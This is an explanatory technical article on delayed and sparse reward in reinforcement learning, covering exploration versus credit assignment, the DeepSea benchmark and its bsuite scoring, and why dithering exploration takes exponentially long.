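# Delayed Reward in Deep Reinforcement Learning: Exploration, Credit Assignment, DeepSea and the Effective Horizon

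## Reinforcement learning when the reward comes late

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much total reward as it can. The agent might play chess, control a robot's legs or write code. The reward is a number. It is the only feedback the agent gets, and nobody shows it the right moves. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to learn this behaviour.

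A simulated robot learning to run can receive reward at every moment for its forward speed. A chess program receives nothing until the game ends, perhaps after forty moves, and then gets a single reward for a win, loss or draw. Late reward creates two problems that are easy to confuse. The first is exploration, which means finding some course of action that earns any reward at all. The second is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions caused the reward. An agent can do well at one and fail at the other, and the two problems have different remedies.

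### States, policies, returns and the Q-function

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment (the position on the board, say), picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for acting that gives each action a probability in each state. The random policy, a useful baseline, gives every action the same probability in every state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game.

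The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. A small change in γ can greatly change how much a late reward counts. A reward of 1 that is 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 now if γ = 0.99, but less than 0.00003 if γ = 0.9. Regret is how much less return an agent gets than the optimal policy would, summed or averaged over its episodes.

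The Q-function gives the expected return from taking a certain action in a certain state and then following a given policy. Every policy has its own. The most useful one belongs to the optimal policy, and some authors reserve the letter Q for it, as Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, does. An agent that knew this optimal Q-function, Q⋆, would not have to plan: it could take the action with the highest value in each state and act optimally. Q⋆ satisfies the Bellman equation:

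Q⋆(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q⋆(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and E is the expectation over the environment's randomness. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. For a fixed policy, an average over the policy's choices replaces the maximum. The equation relates values in each state only to values in the states that immediately follow, so a reward at the end of an episode affects the value of the first action only through the values at every step in between.

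Q-learning, one of the oldest algorithms in the field, turns the equation into an update. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action just taken a small fraction of the way towards the right-hand side, which it computes using its current estimates for the next state.

### How three common algorithms learn and explore

DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate Q⋆. It stores past steps in memory, replays random batches of them and applies Q-learning to each step, using an older, frozen copy of the network to estimate the value of the next state. *Space-Sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) describes DQN's default exploration method, epsilon-greedy, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

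A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the expected return from each state. After a few steps, it adds the rewards received to the critic's estimate of the return still to come, and compares the total with what the critic had predicted. It then makes actions that beat the prediction more probable. A2C explores by sampling actions from the actor's probabilities. Training usually includes an entropy bonus, a small term that favours spread-out probabilities, so that the policy does not settle on one action too soon.

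PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is also an actor-critic method. It uses each batch of experience for several rounds of updates, and clips its objective to remove the incentive to move an action's probability far from its value when the agent collected the batch. Like A2C, it explores by sampling actions from its own policy, optionally with an entropy bonus.

All three randomize each step separately. Epsilon-greedy is the clearest example of dithering, which means exploring by adding independent random noise to each action. Sampling from a policy is a little better because training changes the action probabilities, but it doesn't commit the agent to a random plan that lasts for several steps. This rarely matters when rewards are plentiful. Ma and Lee (2025) observe in *EUBRL* that heuristics like epsilon-greedy often fall short when rewards are sparse or horizons are long.

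### Three tasks of four steps

A toy environment has two actions, A and B, and episodes of four steps. The state records the actions taken so far. There are 16 possible action sequences, and the correct one is A, B, B, A, but the agent doesn't know this. Three versions of the task differ only in their reward functions.

The stepwise task gives a reward of 1 for each correct action as soon as the agent takes it. The lump-sum task gives the same total reward, but all of it after the fourth step. The lock, named after a combination lock, gives a reward of 4 after the fourth step if the whole sequence is correct and 0 otherwise.

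| Task | Rewards for A, A, A, A | Rewards for A, B, B, A | Sequences with a non-zero return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stepwise | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15 of 16 |
| Lump-sum | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 15 of 16 |
| Lock | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1 of 16 |

The stepwise task has dense reward, which arrives at nearly every step and reflects how good the recent actions were. One episode of A, A, A, A is enough to show which of the four choices were right.

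In the lump-sum task the reward is delayed, meaning that it arrives well after the actions that earned it, but it is not rare. Almost any episode brings some reward, so the agent finds it easily. However, when A, A, A, A earns a reward of 2, the agent cannot tell which two of the four actions were correct, and there are six possibilities. One way to narrow them down is to change a single action and play again. B, A, A, A earns 1, so the first A must have been correct.

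Averaging works too, even if the agent always acts at random. Episodes that open with A have an average return of 2.5, and those that open with B have an average of 1.5. The other three actions add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.9, but this averages out over many episodes. If the task is stretched to 100 steps, the gap between a right and a wrong action is still 1, while the noise grows to about 5. Delay alone need not make a task hard, since about a thousand random episodes would then usually be enough to find the right action at all hundred steps, because every episode carries information about every step.

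The lock's reward is not only delayed but also sparse, meaning that it is zero for almost all action sequences. The random policy opens the lock once in 16 episodes on average. This is manageable with four steps, but each further step doubles the expected number of episodes, which reaches about a million at 20 steps and about 10³⁰ at 100. The agent learns almost nothing from failures, since a sequence with one mistake gets the same reward as a sequence with four. Credit assignment is trivial, however, because every action in the successful sequence was necessary, and the agent can repeat the whole sequence once it has opened the lock.

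Sparse reward can also be immediate. In a row of slot machines where only one ever pays out, reward is sparse but comes without delay.

Most real tasks combine the two difficulties, which makes it hard to tell why an agent fails. In *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, a collection of small diagnostic experiments, Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) describe a researcher who believes that solving a large problem depends on better exploration, builds an agent designed to explore better, and sees no improvement. The new agent may explore no better than the old one, or exploration may never have been the bottleneck and the agent may be unable to assign credit across more than 20 steps. The agent's score on the large problem won't show which explanation is right, but a test that isolates exploration or credit assignment might.

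### Myopic agents and myopic exploration

The word "myopic" turns up on both sides of this divide, with different meanings.

A myopic agent gives little or no weight to rewards beyond the next few steps. In the extreme case, γ = 0, it counts only the immediate reward, which is all it needs to solve the stepwise task. On the lump-sum task it learns only the last action, because the first three never bring an immediate reward. If it guesses those three, it averages 2.5 out of 4. More data would not help, because the agent's objective ignores later rewards. Even with a complete record of all 16 sequences and their rewards, it would have no basis for preferring one opening move to the other.

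*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) calls exploration myopic when it values only what the next action will reveal. An agent can have this defect even if it gives distant rewards full weight. Myopic exploration improves on dithering in one respect, because a myopic explorer stops trying actions it already knows to be bad, whereas epsilon-greedy keeps sampling them indefinitely.

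On the lock, however, a myopic explorer soon runs out of reasons to explore at the opening step. After it has tried A and B there once each, it knows what both do, namely pay nothing and lead to the second step. Most of the sequences behind those openings remain untried, but the explorer puts no value on getting to them. Now add a charge of 0.01 for every A. Unless the agent has some prior reason to expect a prize further on, it will open with B from then on, and A, B, B, A is out of its reach for good. (DeepSea, the grid-shaped test that the 2017 paper uses as its main example, has a small cost of this sort on the moves that lead to the prize.)

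In the alternative, called deep exploration, the agent also values reaching states where it can learn something many steps later. It would accept the loss of 0.01 and choose A first, because A leads to sequences it has not tried.

### Early work on the two problems

The first of these problems to be described was credit assignment, which Marvin Minsky stated in 1961 with games such as chess and checkers in mind. A game ends in a win or a loss, but a vast number of internal decisions went into the result, and a learning machine has to divide the credit among them. Minsky thought that giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit would work only in special cases where the decisions contribute more or less independently. The lump-sum task is such a case, which is why plain averaging solves it. Computer programs are not, because their instructions depend on one another. Minsky's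 cautionary example was a system by Friedberg that tried to write 64-instruction programs by reinforcing individual instructions whenever a whole program worked. It solved some very simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have.

Small tests of exploration came much later. In 2000, Strens published results on one still in use, Chain, which he took from earlier work by Dearden, Friedman and Russell. Chain has five states in a row. Action a moves the agent one state forward with no reward, except in the fifth state, where the agent stays put and gets a reward of 10. Action b gives an immediate reward of 2 and sends the agent back to the start. One time in five, the agent's action has the opposite effect. The best policy is always to choose a, which gives a total reward of 3,677 per 1,000 steps on average.

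Q-learning with occasional random actions earned 1,594 in its first 1,000 steps and 1,602 in its eighth 1,000. An agent that always chooses b earns about 1,600 per 1,000 steps, because it collects 2 on the 80% of steps without a slip, so Q-learning had settled on the small reward and stayed with it. Strens's own method earned 3,158 in the first 1,000 steps and 3,643 in the eighth. It drew a random hypothesis about how the whole environment worked, consistent with the data so far, and acted on it until the agent returned to the start, so it explored in one direction for several steps.

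*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced E³ (Explicit Explore or Exploit), an algorithm with a finite bound on learning time in general Markov decision processes. Previously known results for this general case were asymptotic. Q-learning, for example, converges to the right values if the agent visits every state infinitely often, but this leaves open how the agent should explore and how long learning will take.

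E³ counts a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate the consequences well. It builds a model of the known states and treats all other states as one extra state. It then computes two plans of T steps each, where T is the number of steps over which performance is judged. One plan maximizes reward within the known states, and the other maximizes the chance of leaving them, regardless of reward. The central lemma is that at least one of these plans must be good. If the optimal policy earns its return inside the known region, the agent can match it there. If not, the optimal policy must leave that region with reasonable probability within T steps, so a plan for leaving exists. Each time the agent leaves, it gathers more data on an unfamiliar state, and there are finitely many such states. The number of steps E³ needs for near-optimal performance therefore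 grows only polynomially with the number of states and with T.

Kearns and Singh's theorem shows that planned multi-step exploration is sufficient for polynomial-time learning, but people often cite it as if it proved slightly more. For example, the 2017 paper on deep exploration by Osband and colleagues credits Kearns and Singh with having "identified the necessity" of multi-step exploration. The evidence against simpler methods comes from examples such as the lock, where dithering takes exponentially long. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state and that there are few enough states to keep statistics on each, which rules out most of the problems to which people apply deep networks.

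RiverSwim illustrates the point about sequences of actions with only six states. Strehl and Littman (2008) used it to compare exploration methods in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, having introduced it in an earlier paper. The agent starts near the left end of a river. Swimming left, with the current, always works, and gives a reward of 5 at the leftmost state. Swimming right usually leaves the agent where it was, sometimes moves it one state forward and occasionally sets it back. The rightmost state gives a reward of 10,000, but this can't influence an agent that has never reached it. Strehl and Littman report that a simple algorithm with epsilon-greedy exploration failed to learn the task quickly. E³ and three other methods that direct their exploration all found the larger reward within the 5,000 steps of the experiment.

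Researchers still use these small problems. Ma and Lee tested their method on Chain in 2025, where it earned a total reward of 3,473 in the first 1,000 steps, and Störck and colleagues used RiverSwim in 2026. Both papers also used DeepSea, which experimenters can make as deep as a test requires, an advantage over the five-state Chain and six-state RiverSwim.

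## How the DeepSea test is built and scored

DeepSea is a combination lock laid out on a grid. The experimenter chooses its depth N, which is both the side length of the grid and the number of steps in an episode. Several versions exist, and the rules below are from bsuite, the *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* that Osband and colleagues introduced in 2019.

### The rules

The agent starts each episode in the top-left cell of an N by N grid. At every step it chooses action 0 or action 1 and moves down one row. One action also moves it one column left, and the other moves it one column right. The environment randomly assigns these directions to the actions in each cell and then keeps them fixed, so the agent can learn them. A left move at the left edge takes the agent straight down. The episode ends after N steps, one in each row.

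Moving left gives a reward of 0, and moving right gives a reward of −0.01/N. An agent that moves right at every step, including the last one in the bottom-right cell, gets an additional reward of 1. The rewards for the N right moves add up to −0.01, so the best possible return is 0.99 at every depth.

A single left move puts the prize out of reach for the rest of the episode, because the agent needs every step to cross the grid in time. Only one of the 2^N action sequences reaches the prize, but there are far fewer cells to visit. The agent can never enter the cells above the diagonal, which leaves N(N + 1)/2 cells, or 1,275 at depth 50, as Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) point out in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. The lock in the previous section had a separate state for every history of actions, so it would have about 10¹⁵ states at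 50 steps. In DeepSea, many histories lead to the same cell. If an agent used what it had learned to reach and take one untried action per episode, it would try both actions in every reachable cell within 2,550 episodes. Failure at depth 50 therefore has more to do with how an agent explores than with the size of the environment.

### A grid with four rows

At N = 4, each move to the right has a penalty of 0.0025. The table shows which action moves the agent right in each cell it can reach, under one possible assignment of actions.

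| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Row 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Row 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent chooses 1, 0, 0, 1. Each of these actions moves it right. The first three take it down the diagonal from row 1, column 1 to row 4, column 4, where it takes the fourth. Its rewards are −0.0025, −0.0025, −0.0025 and 0.9975, which add up to 0.99.

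In another episode, the agent chooses action 1 four times. The first move takes it right, to row 2, column 2. There, action 1 means left, so the agent moves to row 3, column 1. The furthest it can now reach by the bottom row is column 2, but it cannot tell from its observations or rewards that it can no longer succeed. It moves right twice more, receiving a penalty each time, and ends with a return of −0.0075.

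Of the 15 losing sequences, the one that never moves right has the best return, 0. The worst are the four that move right on three of their four moves. An agent that compares its losing sequences will learn to move right less often.

### What the design choices are for

The penalty creates this misleading comparison. Without it, every losing episode would have a return of 0, and an agent that had never found the prize would have no reason to favour either direction. Dividing the penalty by N keeps its total at 0.01 however deep the grid is, so it stays far smaller than the prize and returns at different depths are directly comparable.

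The random assignment of actions prevents an agent from succeeding just by repeating one action. If action 1 meant "right" everywhere, an agent could reach the reward at any depth by always choosing it. A neural network might well learn this rule by accident, since it uses many of the same weights in every cell, and an update that raises the value of action 1 in one cell often raises it in others. An exploration method that tends to repeat actions could also reach the reward without identifying where there was something to learn.

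Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, tested a version of epsilon-greedy that, when it explores, picks a random action and repeats it for a random number of steps. The probability of n repeats is proportional to 1/n², so most runs are short but a few are very long. On a 20-step DeepSea in which the actions mean the same thing everywhere, a single exploratory choice at the start has about a 1 in 64 chance of moving the agent right for all 20 steps and reaching the reward, compared with about one in a million for 20 independent random choices. The repeating method learned much faster than epsilon-greedy on this version. When Dabney and colleagues randomised what the actions meant in each cell, it did no better than epsilon-greedy.

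This is good evidence that the assignment matters, but only for one of the two shortcuts. The agents in the experiment stored their values in a table, with a separate entry for each action in each cell, so they could not generalise between cells. The nearest evidence for neural networks comes from a different task, a version of RiverSwim that Wahab and colleagues used, in which the network's input is a single number for the agent's position. They noticed that a freshly initialised network often gives higher values to higher inputs, and in the standard set-up the large reward lies at the high end. This made Bootstrapped DQN, an agent designed for deep exploration, "look artificially good", so they reversed the input to remove the advantage. Their remark shows how an arbitrary labelling can help a network explore in the right direction, although it does not concern DeepSea's actions.

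DeepSea's input avoids that problem. The agent sees a one-hot encoding of its position, a list of N² numbers with a 1 for the current cell and 0 for all the others. Row and column numbers would give neighbouring cells similar inputs, so a network could extend a trend from the cells it was trained on to those further right. In the one-hot encoding, any two cells are equally different. A linear function of this input with no constant term is equivalent to a table with one entry per cell and action.

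The proviso matters in practice. When Wahab and colleagues gave two other exploration methods a linear layer with a constant term, both learned DeepSea quickly under one choice of training target, which surprised them because neither method gives the agent a reason to try an action for the first time. They traced the success partly to the constant, which kept growing during training and raised the estimated value of every action, including those the agent had never tried. Without the constant, and in a test without rewards, neither method covered the whole grid. Deep networks have constant terms and shared weights in every layer, so one-hot input reduces accidental generalisation but doesn't eliminate it.

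### Versions of the test

Osband and colleagues introduced DeepSea in their 2017 paper on deep exploration, drawing it as a boat that sinks towards a chest. The chest holds either treasure, worth 1, or a bomb, worth −1, and the agent initially considers them equally likely. Opening the chest is therefore worth 0 on average, and reaching it incurs a penalty, so an agent that only seeks reward has reason not to go. If the chest holds a bomb, the best policy is to go left, for a return of 0. An agent that never explores therefore acts optimally half the time by luck. The bsuite version always contains treasure, so every run tests exploration.

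The 2017 version also penalizes right moves only on the diagonal. Once the agent is off the diagonal, its actions no longer affect its return. In the four-row grid, moving right three times and then left would still earn −0.0075, but moving left first and then right three times would earn 0. The bsuite version penalizes right moves everywhere, so even an agent that can no longer reach the large reward has a small incentive to move left.

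bsuite includes a stochastic variant too. By Ma and Lee's account of it, a right move fails with probability 1/N, and the rewards in the treasure cell and the bottom-left cell carry random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Even an agent that always tries to go right now reaches the treasure in only a little over a third of episodes, whatever the depth. The noise is as large as the prize itself. An agent that goes left all the way will often see a reward of 1 or more in the bottom-left corner, where the true average is 0, and needs repeated visits to find out that there is nothing there.

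| Version | Cost of a right move | Reward for the last right move | Do moves ever fail? | Best expected return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 paper | 0.01/N, on the diagonal only | 1 or −1 | No | 0.99 or 0 |
| bsuite | 0.01/N | 1 | No | 0.99 |
| bsuite, stochastic | 0.01/N | 1 on average | Right moves, with probability 1/N | Roughly 0.36 |
| Wahab and colleagues | 0.01/N, but free on the winning move | 1 | No | 0.99 + 0.01/N |

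Some differences are harmless. Leaving the winning move unpenalised, as in the last row of the table, adds 0.0002 to the best return at depth 50. Dabney and colleagues replace the left move with one straight down, which does not change the winning route. Their terminology is more likely to mislead. They call DeepSea "stochastic" when the meaning of the actions varies between cells, but in bsuite that is the ordinary, deterministic test. A reader comparing results from two papers therefore has to check whether each randomised the actions, rather than rely on the word "stochastic".

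Deep Sea Treasure is a different task from DeepSea. In the Farama Foundation's version, the agent steers a submarine up, down, left or right. It gets one reward equal to the value of any treasure it reaches and a separate reward of −1 for each time step. Researchers use the task to study agents that must trade off several objectives.

### What bsuite is for

bsuite's experiments resemble the unit tests that programmers write to check one part of a program at a time. Osband and colleagues wanted each experiment to target one issue, leave out everything else, push agents beyond their normal range, and run in under half an hour on an ordinary processor. Putting their DQN agent through the whole collection cost less than $6 at 2019 prices. They did not intend it as a leaderboard, or as a replacement for hard problems like Go.

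Osband and colleagues also wanted each experiment to come in many sizes, and their memory test shows why this is useful. The agent sees one of two signals at the start of an episode and must report it N steps later. A2C, using a recurrent network that can carry information from step to step, did well up to N = 30 and was no better than chance beyond that. The cause was easy to find because they had trained the network on stretches of 30 steps. A test fixed at 20 or 40 steps would have shown only whether the agent passed, with no clue to the reason.

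### How bsuite scores DeepSea

bsuite runs the agent at 21 depths (10, 12 and so on up to 50) for 10,000 episodes each. A run passes if the agent's average regret falls below 0.9 in fewer than 2^N episodes, which is how long an agent acting at random would need on average to find the prize once. The score is the share of runs that pass.

The regret threshold of 0.9 is lenient. An agent that always goes left has a regret of 0.99 per episode. If it finds the prize in episode K and collects it every time from then on, its average regret drops below 0.9 at about episode 1.1 × K. An agent therefore passes once it has collected the prize in about one in eleven of its episodes since the start of training.

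The other condition, reaching the threshold in fewer than 2^N episodes, matters only at the two smallest depths, where the limit is 1,024 episodes (depth 10) and 4,096 episodes (depth 12). At depth 14 the limit is 16,384, more than the 10,000 episodes the agent gets, so at the remaining 19 depths any agent that reaches the threshold before the run ends passes.

Random search can pass some of the shallow runs. An agent that acts at random until it first finds the prize, then repeats the winning sequence perfectly, would pass with a probability of about 60% at depths 10 and 12, 42% at depth 14, 13% at depth 16 and 3% at depth 18. Its expected score is about 0.09, so a score of that size is not evidence of deep exploration. An epsilon-greedy agent would usually do worse, because the penalty for moving right teaches it to go left while it searches.

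An agent that passes after 200 episodes also gets the same score as one that takes 9,000. Osband and colleagues call the scoring "quick and dirty", and bsuite also plots the number of episodes an agent needs at each depth against the 2^N curve. The plot shows whether learning time grows exponentially or more slowly as the grid gets deeper, which is the main thing DeepSea can reveal.

The same paper's appendix describes the score a little differently, with depths from 5 to 50 and a required average regret below 90% of the random policy's. For the ordinary test, the two thresholds are almost identical. The random policy moves right half the time and hardly ever finds the treasure, so its regret is about 0.995, and 90% of that is just under 0.9. Only the relative threshold makes sense in the stochastic variant, because the best policy's return averages roughly 0.36 and even an agent that never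 finds the treasure has a regret well below 0.9. Scores may also depend on the software version, since a change to the library will affect how agents score, according to a notice in the code repository, DeepMind's *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning (bsuite)*.

Other researchers score DeepSea differently. Ma and Lee count a run as successful only if the agent matches the optimal policy exactly for several episodes in a row, and they stop the run after 50N² steps. At depth 50, that is 2,500 episodes, a quarter of the number bsuite allows. In one of their experiments, Wahab and colleagues remove the rewards and count how many of the reachable cells the agent visits in 10,000 episodes. This count measures only exploration, so an agent can do well on it without being able to learn from a late reward.

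## Why short-sighted and random exploration take exponentially long

An agent that sought out untried actions could cover a 50-row DeepSea in 2,550 episodes. Most of the common exploration methods do far worse. Some agents stop exploring the right-hand side of the grid after one episode, and others keep trying random actions but need about 10¹⁵ episodes to reach it. Osband and colleagues (2017) analyse both failures using the version of DeepSea whose chest is equally likely to hold treasure or a bomb.

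### Agents that stop going right

Pure exploitation means always taking the action that looks best given the data so far. The agent in Osband and colleagues' analysis knows the layout of the grid, but not which action goes right in each cell or what is in the chest. It averages over these unknowns and follows the policy with the highest expected return, so it has no incentive to reach a chest worth 0 on average.

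The agent could still reach the chest by accident, but only in the first episode, when it has to guess which way each action moves it. With probability 2^-N, all N guesses move it right and it opens the chest. Otherwise, it knows how to move left from the starting cell without a penalty, so it does that in every later episode and never returns to the diagonal.

This failure can happen even without the belief that the chest might hold a bomb. In the bsuite version, the treasure is always present. Suppose a greedy tabular Q-learning agent starts with all its estimates at 0 and breaks ties at random. The first time it moves right from the starting cell, it receives a small penalty, so its estimate for that action becomes negative while the estimate for going left stays at 0. Unless it reaches the treasure in that same episode, it will never go right from the start again. Its chance of success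 is 2^-(N−1), or 1 in 512 at depth 10.

Myopic exploration fails here much as it did on the lock with a penalty for A. A single move in the starting cell reveals what both actions do there, because if one goes left, the other must go right. The agent therefore avoids the penalty in later episodes and explores only cells on the wrong side of the diagonal.

### How long dithering takes

A dithering agent never rules out going right, so it will find the prize eventually. It has to move right at all N steps of an episode. If each move is an independent fair coin toss, the probability of this is

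(1/2)^N = 2^-N.

The expected number of episodes up to and including the first success is the reciprocal, 2^N. This is 1,024 at depth 10, about 1.05 million at depth 20 and about 1.13 × 10¹⁵ at depth 50. (Osband and colleagues call the last figure "over a quintillion", but it is just over a quadrillion.)

An experimenter with a budget of E episodes will see at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − 2^-N)^E:

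| Depth N | 10,000 episodes | 100,000 episodes | 1 million episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99.99% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 15 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.99% |
| 20 | 0.95% | 9.1% | 61% |
| 50 | 1 in 110 billion | 1 in 11 billion | 1 in 1.1 billion |

Left and right moves mostly cancel out, so a random agent stays near the left edge. At depth 50, it reaches the bottom row at about column 6 on average, and it gets to the right half of that row in only about one in 3,300 episodes.

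These figures are close to the best that dithering can do, because the penalty for moving right teaches the agent to prefer left. Once an epsilon-greedy agent prefers left in some cell, it moves right there with probability only ε/2. If it prefers left all along the diagonal, its chance of success falls to (ε/2)^N. With ε = 0.1 and a depth of just 10, the expected wait is about 10¹³ episodes instead of 1,024. This is an extreme case, since the agent may have no preference yet in cells it has rarely visited. A larger ε would shorten the search, but the extra random actions would make it harder for the agent to repeat its success. Even with ε = 0.1, an agent that has learned the optimal policy completes the route in only 8% of episodes at depth 50.

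Boltzmann exploration, another form of dithering, largely avoids both complications. It chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/η), where Q is the estimated value and η is a temperature that controls the amount of randomness. Before the agent finds the prize, the estimates for left and right differ by a single penalty, which is 0.0002 at depth 50, so with η = 0.1 it goes right 49.95% of the time. Once it has learned the value of the prize, the difference is close to 1 and it almost always goes right. But finding the prize in the first place takes slightly more than 2^50 episodes on average.

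An entropy bonus does not solve this problem either. O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, notes that it encourages only local dithering. The most random policy it can produce is the uniform one, which succeeds with probability 2^-N.

O'Donoghue also tested a plain actor-critic agent with a neural network on DeepSea. The number of episodes it needed to reliably reach the prize grew exponentially with depth, and it could not solve depths beyond about 14 within 100,000 episodes. Uniformly random play would probably reach the prize at least once in that many episodes at any depth up to 17. The agent may have done worse because the penalty taught it to go left before it found the prize, or because a single success was not enough for it to learn the route.

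### Learning times compared

The best strategy for DeepSea is to go right wherever the agent knows how and guess elsewhere. Each wrong guess ends the attempt but reveals the correct action in one more cell on the diagonal. Half the guesses are wrong on average, so the agent needs about N/2 episodes, or 26 at depth 50.

This strategy works only because it is tailored to the grid. Osband and colleagues compare it with more general methods, including optimistic and randomised ones. Optimistic methods act as if unexplored options were as good as they could plausibly be, while randomised methods act on a value estimate drawn at random from the plausible ones.

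| Exploration method | Expected episodes to learn the optimal policy |
| --- | --- |
| Optimal for DeepSea | Order N |
| Optimistic | Order N |
| Randomised | Order N |
| Dithering | Order 2^N |
| Pure exploitation | Infinite |
| Myopic | Infinite |

The paper's text gives an expected waiting time of order 2^N for pure exploitation and myopic exploration, but this contradicts its table, which is correct. These agents get no second chance if the first episode fails, so they will almost certainly never find the treasure, and their expected waiting time is infinite.

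The order-N results apply to agents that know the grid's layout in advance. An agent that has to discover where each action leads needs more episodes, and the figure of 2,550 episodes at depth 50 accounts for this. That is about a hundred times as many as the best strategy needs, but dithering would need more than 400 billion times as many as the 2,550.

### Tasks that are hard for every algorithm

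On some tasks, better exploration hardly helps. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove a worst-case result for deterministic tasks with A actions and T steps per episode. They count the steps an algorithm needs to have at least a 50% chance of returning an optimal policy. One algorithm needs at most T × ⌈A^T/2⌉ steps on every such task, where the brackets mean rounding up. For any algorithm, there is also a task on which it needs at least T × (⌈A^T/2⌉ − 1) steps. Even the best algorithm therefore needs about T × A^T/2 steps in the worst case.

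The proof uses a family of tasks like the lock from the opening section, each with a different winning sequence out of A^T possible sequences. A failed episode rules out only one sequence, so the algorithm has to try about half of them to have an even chance of finding the right one.

With two actions and 50 steps, an agent that never repeats an action sequence needs about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ episodes for an even chance of finding the reward. Random play sometimes repeats sequences, so it needs about 7.8 × 10¹⁴. Avoiding repeats saves only 28% of the episodes on these tasks.

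DeepSea avoids this worst case because many action sequences lead to the same cell. After 25 moves, there are about 34 million possible sequences, but the agent must be in one of only 26 cells. Whatever it learns about a cell applies to every sequence that leads there.

According to Laidlaw and colleagues, R-MAX, an optimistic algorithm, needs at most S × A × T steps in a deterministic task with S states, A actions and T steps per episode. For DeepSea at depth 50, this is 1,275 × 2 × 50 = 127,500 steps, or the same 2,550 episodes as before. The bound does not help in the 50-step lock because S is far too large.

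For random exploration, a small number of states is not enough. The agent must also have a reasonable chance of reaching the states that matter, and in DeepSea its chance of reaching the bottom-right cell is only 2^-(N−1). (Many standard benchmarks are far easier than this worst case, even for agents that explore randomly.)

### Repeating random actions

Dabney and colleagues based temporally extended epsilon-greedy on the hypothesis that dithering fails only because it changes direction so often. This method, described in the previous section, repeats a random action for a random number of steps. Ordinary epsilon-greedy gives every sequence of k exploratory actions the same probability, and changing ε raises or lowers all of these probabilities together. The temporally extended version makes long runs of a single action much more likely than other sequences.

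Dabney and colleagues tried several distributions of run lengths on a chain where larger rewards lie further away. When long runs were too rare, the agent seldom reached the larger rewards, but when they were too common, it spent nearly all its time exploring. Their preferred distribution falls between these extremes and resembles some models of how animals search for food.

On DeepSea, the method lost its whole advantage over epsilon-greedy once the meanings of the actions varied between cells, and tuning could not have restored it. The same limit applies to any rule that assigns fixed probabilities to action sequences without using what the agent has learned. There are 2^N ways to assign the actions along the diagonal, and each makes a different sequence the one that reaches the reward. Because the rule's probabilities add up to 1, its chance of success, averaged over all assignments, is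 exactly 2^-N. Favouring long runs of the same action only raises the chance for some assignments by lowering it for others. The average waiting time is therefore at least 2^N episodes, and it is higher if the rule favours some sequences, because the slow cases add more to the average than the fast ones subtract.

The same bias toward repetition can help on tasks with more regular controls. In most video games, pushing the joystick left has roughly the same effect from one moment to the next. Dabney and colleagues added their method to R2D2, a descendant of DQN with memory, and tested it on 57 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, the median score rose from 16.4 to 17.8. The average shortfall from the human score, counting games at or above that score as zero, fell from 0.102 to 0.077. Repetition is therefore useful in many environments, but exploring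 DeepSea with it still takes exponentially long.

### The policy gradient before the first success

Policy-gradient methods, including A2C and PPO, adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that increases the expected return. REINFORCE, the simplest of them, plays an episode and changes the probability of each action it took in proportion to the return. If every episode has a return of 0, every update is 0 and the policy does not change. On DeepSea, the only nonzero rewards the agent receives before its first success are penalties for going right.

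More data would not necessarily fix this. Suppose an agent that follows the random policy could calculate its expected return exactly. Going right instead of left at the first step raises its chance of the prize from 0 to 2^-(N−1) but incurs a penalty of 0.01/N. At depth 10, the expected gain is 0.0020 and the penalty is 0.0010, so following the exact gradient makes the agent more likely to go right. At depth 12, the gain is 0.0005 and the penalty is 0.0008, so following the gradient makes it more likely to go left. At depth 50, the gain is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and the penalty is 0.0002. From depth 12 onwards, even an exact gradient initially makes the agent less likely to take the first step towards the prize.

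Without a penalty, the gradient becomes too small to be useful. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse a chain of H + 2 states with four actions and a reward only at the far end. They consider policies that give every action some probability but choose the correct one less than a quarter of the time in each state. If the chain is long enough, the size of the exact gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4). For H = 600, this is about 3 × 10⁻⁷², which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, yet the policy's expected return is at least 75 below the optimum. Many of the higher derivatives are just as small on long chains, so using curvature doesn't help either.

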